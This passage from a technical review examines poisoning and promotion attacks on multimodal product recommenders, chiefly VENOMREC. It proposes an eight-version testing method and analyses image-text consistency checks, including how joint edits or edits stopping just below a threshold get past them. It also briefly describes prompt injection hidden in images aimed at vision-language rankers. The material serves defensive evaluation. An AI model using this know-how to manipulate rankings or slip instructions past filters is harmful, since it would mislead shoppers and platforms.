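The larger model isn't a better recommender in these tests. Without an attack, its top ten on Clothing contained the right item 16.0% of the time, compared with 22.3% for T5-small. We therefore can't infer much from these results about how a more capable model would respond to the attack.

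DiffMM is a multimodal recommender outside the VIP5 family, so it better tests whether the attack transfers. VENOMREC reached an ER@20 of 63.4% on Clothing, 88.7% on Sports and 89.6% on Toys, compared with 55.5%, 31.1% and 15.6% for Shadowcast. In the top ten on Clothing, the two were almost level, at 36.6% for VENOMREC and 35.1% for Shadowcast. The attack evidently doesn't depend on VIP5, but Shadowcast is the only competitor in this test, so better fake histories could explain much of the difference.

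DiffMM probably also ranked short lists. Its clean hit rate in the top ten was 34.6% on Clothing, whereas Xian and colleagues measured a Recall@10 of 3.84% for VBPR on Amazon clothing data.

VENOMREC achieved its highest exposure on MicroLens, the short-video data from the study of covers and titles. Guan and colleagues used data from 100,000 users. VENOMREC put the target in the top ten for 80.7% of users in the few-shot setting and 79.1% in the zero-shot setting, while Shadowcast stayed below 0.1%. In the zero-shot setting, VENOMREC put the target in the top 20 for 98.6% of users. The clean hit rate in the top ten was 21.6%, again about what VIP5 achieves with lists of 100.

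These results extend the attack to another kind of content, but they don't show whether the argument about agreement also holds. Guan and colleagues published no ablation for MicroLens, DiffMM or T5-base, so it is unknown how much of the attack's effect comes from coordination in any of the three.

Promoting several items at once is much harder. On Clothing, ER@20 fell from 71.7% with one target to 29.0% per target with three and 13.0% with five. Guan and colleagues give two explanations, and the more convincing is that the same number of accounts has to serve more targets. The other is that the targets compete with each other, but five items fit easily into 20 places. Total exposure averaged 0.72 target appearances per user with one target, 0.87 with three and 0.65 with five, so it changed much less than exposure per target.

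The row for one target repeats the main Clothing results, so those results appear to come from promoting a single product. Results for another product could be quite different, and the extra targets in this test may simply have been harder to promote. The tables don't show how much results vary across targets or repeated training runs.

### What the defences check

Guan and colleagues tested three defences. ER@20 stayed at or above 0.636 under each of them.

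- AE Filter looks for unusual accounts. It trains an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input, on statistics of genuine histories, such as their length and the popularity of the items. It removes accounts that the network reconstructs poorly.
- LexNorm cleans up the text by converting it to lower case, removing punctuation and repeated words, and limiting its length.
- Freq-Rarity removes words that are rare or absent in genuine reviews and product data.

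None of these defences inspects the images or compares them with the text, so the experiment doesn't show how VENOMREC would fare against a check aimed at its main idea. The defences also suit other attacks better. A history of bestsellers and one obscure product may have quite normal popularity statistics. LexNorm would undo an attack that adds punctuation, but VENOMREC replaces whole words with plausible ones. The new words are unlikely to be rare, because they bring the description closer to those of bestsellers.

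A check that compares image and text might work, but the published measurements are inconclusive. Guan and colleagues define a coherence score as the cosine similarity between the image and text embeddings. On Clothing, this score fell from 0.031 for genuine content to 0.003 after the attack, and it fell on the other datasets too. They interpret the lower scores as better consistency, although by their own definition lower scores mean worse consistency. Even genuine content scores so close to zero that the measure is barely useful for telling whether an image and its text match. An encoder that clearly separates matching from mismatched pairs would give a more useful test.

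The evidence that people wouldn't notice the changes is also weak. The altered text scored about 89 to 92 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the original wording remains, not how natural the result sounds. For images, Guan and colleagues used FID, which measures the distance between two sets of images and is zero when the sets are identical. They call their values of 37 to 43 low, but give no values from other attacks for comparison.

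Overall accuracy would be a poor way to detect the attack. The hit rate in the top ten fell from 22.3% to 22.0% on Clothing, from 26.0% to 24.6% on Sports and from 22.4% to 20.6% on Toys. The Toys result is a relative loss of 8%, which is larger than Guan and colleagues suggest when they call performance "comparable". On Sports, though, the attack that only adds punctuation lowered the rate even further, to 23.9%, so ordinary variation between training runs may explain much of these changes.

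A platform could look at each product's record instead of each account's. A rucksack with five buyers in a year that suddenly gains 39 more, all of whom otherwise bought bestsellers, should stand out even if every account looks normal by itself. The platform could also retrain a small copy of the recommender without the newest reviews and pictures and compare the rucksack's position in the two full rankings. Leaving out the new pictures, text and purchases one at a time would then show which caused the rise.

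## Testing text, metadata and images together

A listing's text, metadata and images can each be original or altered, which gives eight possible versions. Single-modality tests cover the original and the three versions with one alteration, but not the four with two or more. Studies of joint attacks can also omit versions. For example, the VENOMREC ablation by Guan and colleagues doesn't include the version with only the text altered.

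### Eight versions of each listing

To test the rucksack, the tester alters its description, metadata and photograph, then makes a version for each of the eight combinations of original and altered parts. The same recommender scores every version for the same users, against the same competing products. The tester repeats this for perhaps 100 items, chosen before seeing any results. Comparing versions of the same item for the same user keeps differences between popular and obscure products from hiding a small effect.

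The tester also has to decide which edits count as text, metadata or image. Here, the title and description are text, the brand and category are metadata, and words printed on the product are part of the image. Some edits should not change the results. VLM4Rec, for example, doesn't use the title in its item embedding, so changing only the title should leave every score unchanged. If a score changes, the test setup probably contains an error.

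The attacker's total budget should be the same for each altered version, so that the joint attack doesn't get a longer search. If the budget is 600 trial edits, a text-only attack can use all 600 on the description, while a joint attack might use 300 on the description and 300 on the photograph. Each type of input needs its own limit on how noticeable the edits may be, because there is no obvious way to compare changing ten words with changing a pixel by ten brightness levels.

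The tester can also put the separately optimised text and photograph on one listing and compare it with the jointly optimised version, which the MGEO study did not do. If the jointly optimised version still does better, coordinating the text and photograph has helped, even though the two separate searches used 1,200 trials in total.

### The interaction between two modalities

The interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects. Write $Y_0$ for the result with the original listing, $Y_T$ with altered text, $Y_V$ with an altered image and $Y_{TV}$ with both altered:

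$$I_{TV} = (Y_{TV} - Y_0) - (Y_T - Y_0) - (Y_V - Y_0) = Y_{TV} - Y_T - Y_V + Y_0$$

An interaction of zero means that the edits' effects add up. A positive value means that the edits strengthen each other, and a negative value means that they partly duplicate each other's effect. In the earlier rucksack examples, the interaction was −0.209 with the averaged embedding and 0.211 with the false category and the added laptop. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, it was 0.22 ranking places in the attacker's favour, less than the estimated standard error.

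Kapoor, Girija and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems*, argue that multimodal models inherit the vulnerabilities of all their modalities and that this amplifies the threat. More modalities do give an attacker more ways in, but that alone doesn't imply a positive interaction, since the effects of the separate weaknesses could simply add up.

With metadata included ($M$), there are three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction:

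$$Y_{TMV} - Y_0 = E_T + E_M + E_V + I_{TM} + I_{TV} + I_{MV} + I_{TMV}$$

Each $E$ is the effect of altering one modality alone. The last term, $I_{TMV}$, is the change in the text-image interaction when the metadata is altered too. It would be positive if, for example, a false category increased the weight the model gives to a laptop that appears in both the description and the photograph.

If each version requires retraining the model, a tester can start with only five: the original, one version each with only the text, metadata or images changed, and one with all three changed. If the effect of changing all three differs from the sum of the separate effects, the changes interact. Even if the two are equal, positive and negative interactions may have cancelled out.

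Whether an interaction appears, and how large it is, depends on the scale. Suppose altering the text doubles the chance that a model ranks the rucksack first, from 1% to 2%, altering the image does the same, and altering both raises it to 4%. The interaction is one percentage point on a linear scale but zero on a logarithmic scale. The tester should therefore choose the scale before running the experiment.

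### An invented example with a cut-off

Suppose the rucksack's original score is 0.50 and it needs 0.70 to enter the recommendations. Altered text adds 0.12, an altered image adds 0.13 and altered metadata adds 0.04. These numbers are invented, and the effects on the score add up exactly. In the last column, users' cut-offs are spread evenly between 0.60 and 0.80, but the rucksack has the same score for every user.

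| What is altered | Score | Recommended at a cut-off of 0.70 | Exposure with varying cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | No | 0% |
| Text | 0.62 | No | 10% |
| Image | 0.63 | No | 15% |
| Metadata | 0.54 | No | 0% |
| Text and image | 0.75 | Yes | 75% |
| Text and metadata | 0.66 | No | 30% |
| Image and metadata | 0.67 | No | 35% |
| All three | 0.79 | Yes | 95% |

With a cut-off of 0.70, changing any one modality alone does not get the rucksack recommended, but changing both text and image does. If all users have this cut-off, exposure rises from 0% to 100%. The interaction between text and image is zero for the score and 100 percentage points for exposure.

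A tester who reports only exposure might conclude that the model gives extra weight to agreement between text and image, although this model only adds the two effects. If testers reported exposure only for each change separately, they would miss the attack. Reporting scores as well as exposure avoids both mistakes, because the scores show how close each single change came to the cut-off.

Changing the cut-off can reverse the sign of the interaction. At 0.60, changing either the text or the image is enough to pass, so the second change adds no exposure and the interaction is −100 points. At 0.77, only the version with all three changes passes, so even testing every pair would show no effect.

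The last column also shows why metadata needs to be tested together with text and images. Altering metadata alone reaches no users, but it adds 20 points when the text, the image or both are already altered.

Xian and colleagues use the score of the item in place $K$ as the cut-off. For this test, it is better to rank the products without the rucksack and use the score of the $K$th. Otherwise, when the rucksack enters the top $K$, it changes which item is in place $K$, and the cut-off differs between versions. In a ranker that processes all the listings in one prompt, altering one listing can also move its competitors, so the tester should save the complete rankings.

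### Choices that can change the result

Testers can find weak points quickly by altering embeddings directly, but a seller can't upload embeddings. A test on real listings should therefore use edits that a seller could submit and pass them through the platform's own resizing, compression and captioning. Du and colleagues acknowledge that such processing could force an attacker to adapt their method. Testing both ways would show whether a seller could exploit a weakness found in the embeddings.

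**Full catalogue or sampled candidates.** Ranking a small random sample of products can change the measured interaction even when every score stays the same. In the invented example, if sampling lowered the cut-off from 0.70 to 0.60, the interaction in exposure would change from 100 points to −100. Ranking the full catalogue avoids this problem. If the platform first retrieves a shortlist and then ranks it, the tester should record both stages.

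A tester who develops the edits on a surrogate model should still measure all eight versions on the target, because the edits may interact differently there. If the altered text works on the target but the altered image doesn't, the text may have nothing to interact with.

A single trained model is enough to test whether that model is vulnerable to an altered listing. Claims about a type of recommender, a defence or a poisoning attack need several training runs, because results vary from run to run. For example, when Guan and colleagues cleaned the text with LexNorm, a defence, the attack's exposure in the top five rose from 11.6% to 14.8%. The cleaning may have accidentally helped the attack, but ordinary variation between runs could also produce this rise.

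An interaction is harder to measure than a single exposure rate because it combines four results, each with its own error. If exposure varies between independent runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the interaction from one run per version has a standard deviation of 6 points. Five runs per version reduce this to 2.7 points. The three-way interaction combines eight results, so its standard deviation is 3.8 points even with five runs per version (40 in total). Using the same random seed for all eight versions in each set of runs may reduce this noise.

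**Attacks adapted to the defence.** Running old attacks against a new defence can make the defence look better than it is. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the NIST taxonomy cited earlier, recommends that researchers who propose a defence also try to break it. It notes that defences often look very strong until someone tries a new type of attack. The tester should therefore recreate the edits with the defence switched on and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works.

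Vassilev and colleagues also recommend plotting robustness against accuracy and other qualities, because a defence can improve one and worsen another. Xian and colleagues did this for adversarial training and found that settings with more accurate recommendations were usually more vulnerable. For a promotion attack, the tester could plot the target's exposure in the worst of the eight versions against Recall@K for ordinary users.

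### What an image-text consistency check can catch

A consistency check compares the embeddings of a listing's image and text, usually by cosine similarity, and flags the listing if they are too far apart:

$$\text{flag the listing if } \cos(v, t) < \tau$$

Here $v$ is the image embedding, $t$ is the text embedding and $\tau$ is the threshold. To set the threshold, a platform can measure the image-text similarity of each listing it trusts and choose the value that 99% of them exceed. About 1% of comparable honest listings would then be wrongly flagged. A higher threshold catches more mismatches but flags more honest sellers.

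Honest listings can score low, for example when the photograph shows a closed box, the title is mostly part numbers, or the model in a photograph of a belt is wearing five other products. A single threshold for the whole catalogue could flag a large share of the listings in categories where this is common and hardly any dresses, so a separate threshold for each category would be fairer.

Even a low false-alarm rate can create a lot of review work. If a marketplace has ten million listings and one in a thousand is manipulated, a check that catches 60% of the manipulated ones finds 6,000. If it also flags 1% of honest listings, it raises 99,900 false alarms, so only about one flagged listing in 18 is manipulated. The platform could reduce this work by reviewing only flagged listings that have recently risen in the rankings, but it would then miss new listings with no earlier rank.

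The rucksack vectors show which attacks get past the check. The original text vector is (0.8, 0.6), the original image vector is (0, 1), the user vector is (1, 0), and the threshold is 0.5. An attack moves each vector it alters to (1, 0).

| What is altered | Recommendation score | Image-text similarity | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.447 | 0.6 | No |
| Text | 0.707 | 0 | Yes |
| Image | 0.949 | 0.8 | No |
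| Text and image | 1 | 1 | No |

The check catches the altered text but passes the joint attack, which has a perfect similarity score. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between the two vectors, so turning both by the same angle leaves it unchanged. The check also passes the altered image, because the new image happens to be closer to the text than the original was. A high score means that the image and text agree, but they may still describe the product incorrectly.

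An attacker who knows the threshold can also stop just before reaching it. In this example, the text vector can move as far as (0.866, 0.5), which keeps the similarity at 0.5 but raises the recommendation score only from 0.447 to 0.5. The check therefore limits an attacker who can change only the text. It is useful where the platform takes the product photographs itself, but much less useful where the seller supplies both the text and the photographs.

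VENOMREC already includes a step of this kind, rejecting replacement words that would make the text fit the image much less well. The attack still lowered average image-text similarity on all three Amazon datasets. A check might detect a drop like this if similarity varies very little among unaltered listings, but Guan and colleagues report only averages. The share of unaltered and altered listings below each possible threshold would show whether a check could tell the two groups apart.

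If platform staff assign the category, the system can also compare the image and the text with a description of that category. An attacker who moves both towards laptop accessories would then move them away from "rucksacks". This check wouldn't catch a false claim that fits the correct category, such as describing a canvas rucksack as leather. Comparing a listing with its earlier version could catch that edit, but would also flag a seller who replaces a poor photograph with a better one.

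QuISE and the defence for video covers and titles don't rely on agreement between image and text. Both have measured benefits, but on different tasks, so their results don't show how many manipulated product listings a consistency check would catch. Running the eight versions with and without the check would measure this, and running the check on unaltered listings would show how often it raises false alarms.

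### Guidance from NIST and OWASP

Vassilev and colleagues write that having the same information in several modalities doesn't necessarily protect a multimodal model, even when an attacker alters only one of them. Combining modalities doesn't seem to improve robustness either if the model is trained only on clean data. This is a reason for caution about the "semantic anchor" that Guan and colleagues describe, because an unaltered modality that limits an attack on one recommender can do little to limit it on another.

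Vassilev and colleagues conclude that defences based only on single-modality changes are unlikely to be robust, because attackers can also change several modalities at once. The evidence they cite comes from multimodal models in general, so it doesn't establish how large the effect is in recommenders, but it does support testing changes to each modality alone and in combination.

They also warn that adversarial training may require too much computation as the number of combinations grows. Three modalities can be altered in seven combinations, and adding video raises that to 15. Testing a trained model takes much less computation, since 100 items require only 700 altered listings and no retraining. A platform could run the test first and train only against the combinations that prove dangerous. The NIST guidance is voluntary and deliberately does not specify how organisations should decide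 whether to use a system given the known attacks.

*LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, covers a different kind of manipulation, in which an input changes a language model's behaviour in ways its operator didn't intend. OWASP warns that attackers could hide instructions in an image that accompanies harmless text, and that such cross-modal attacks may be hard to detect with current techniques.

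This risk applies mainly to recommenders in which a language model follows written instructions, such as the vision-language ranker in the MGEO study. A plain CLIP encoder doesn't follow instructions, although words in a picture can still shift the picture's embedding. A tester should treat false product claims and hidden instructions as separate kinds of image edit, because a filter that removes one may leave the other.

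OWASP's *Input threats*, a separate guide, groups evasion and prompt injection as attacks on a system already in use. The eight-version test covers both if the altered listings go to the trained model. Poisoning needs a second test, in which the tester adds the altered content to the training data, retrains the model and measures exposure. The tester should use the same target listing in every version when measuring exposure, so that any difference comes from what the model learned.
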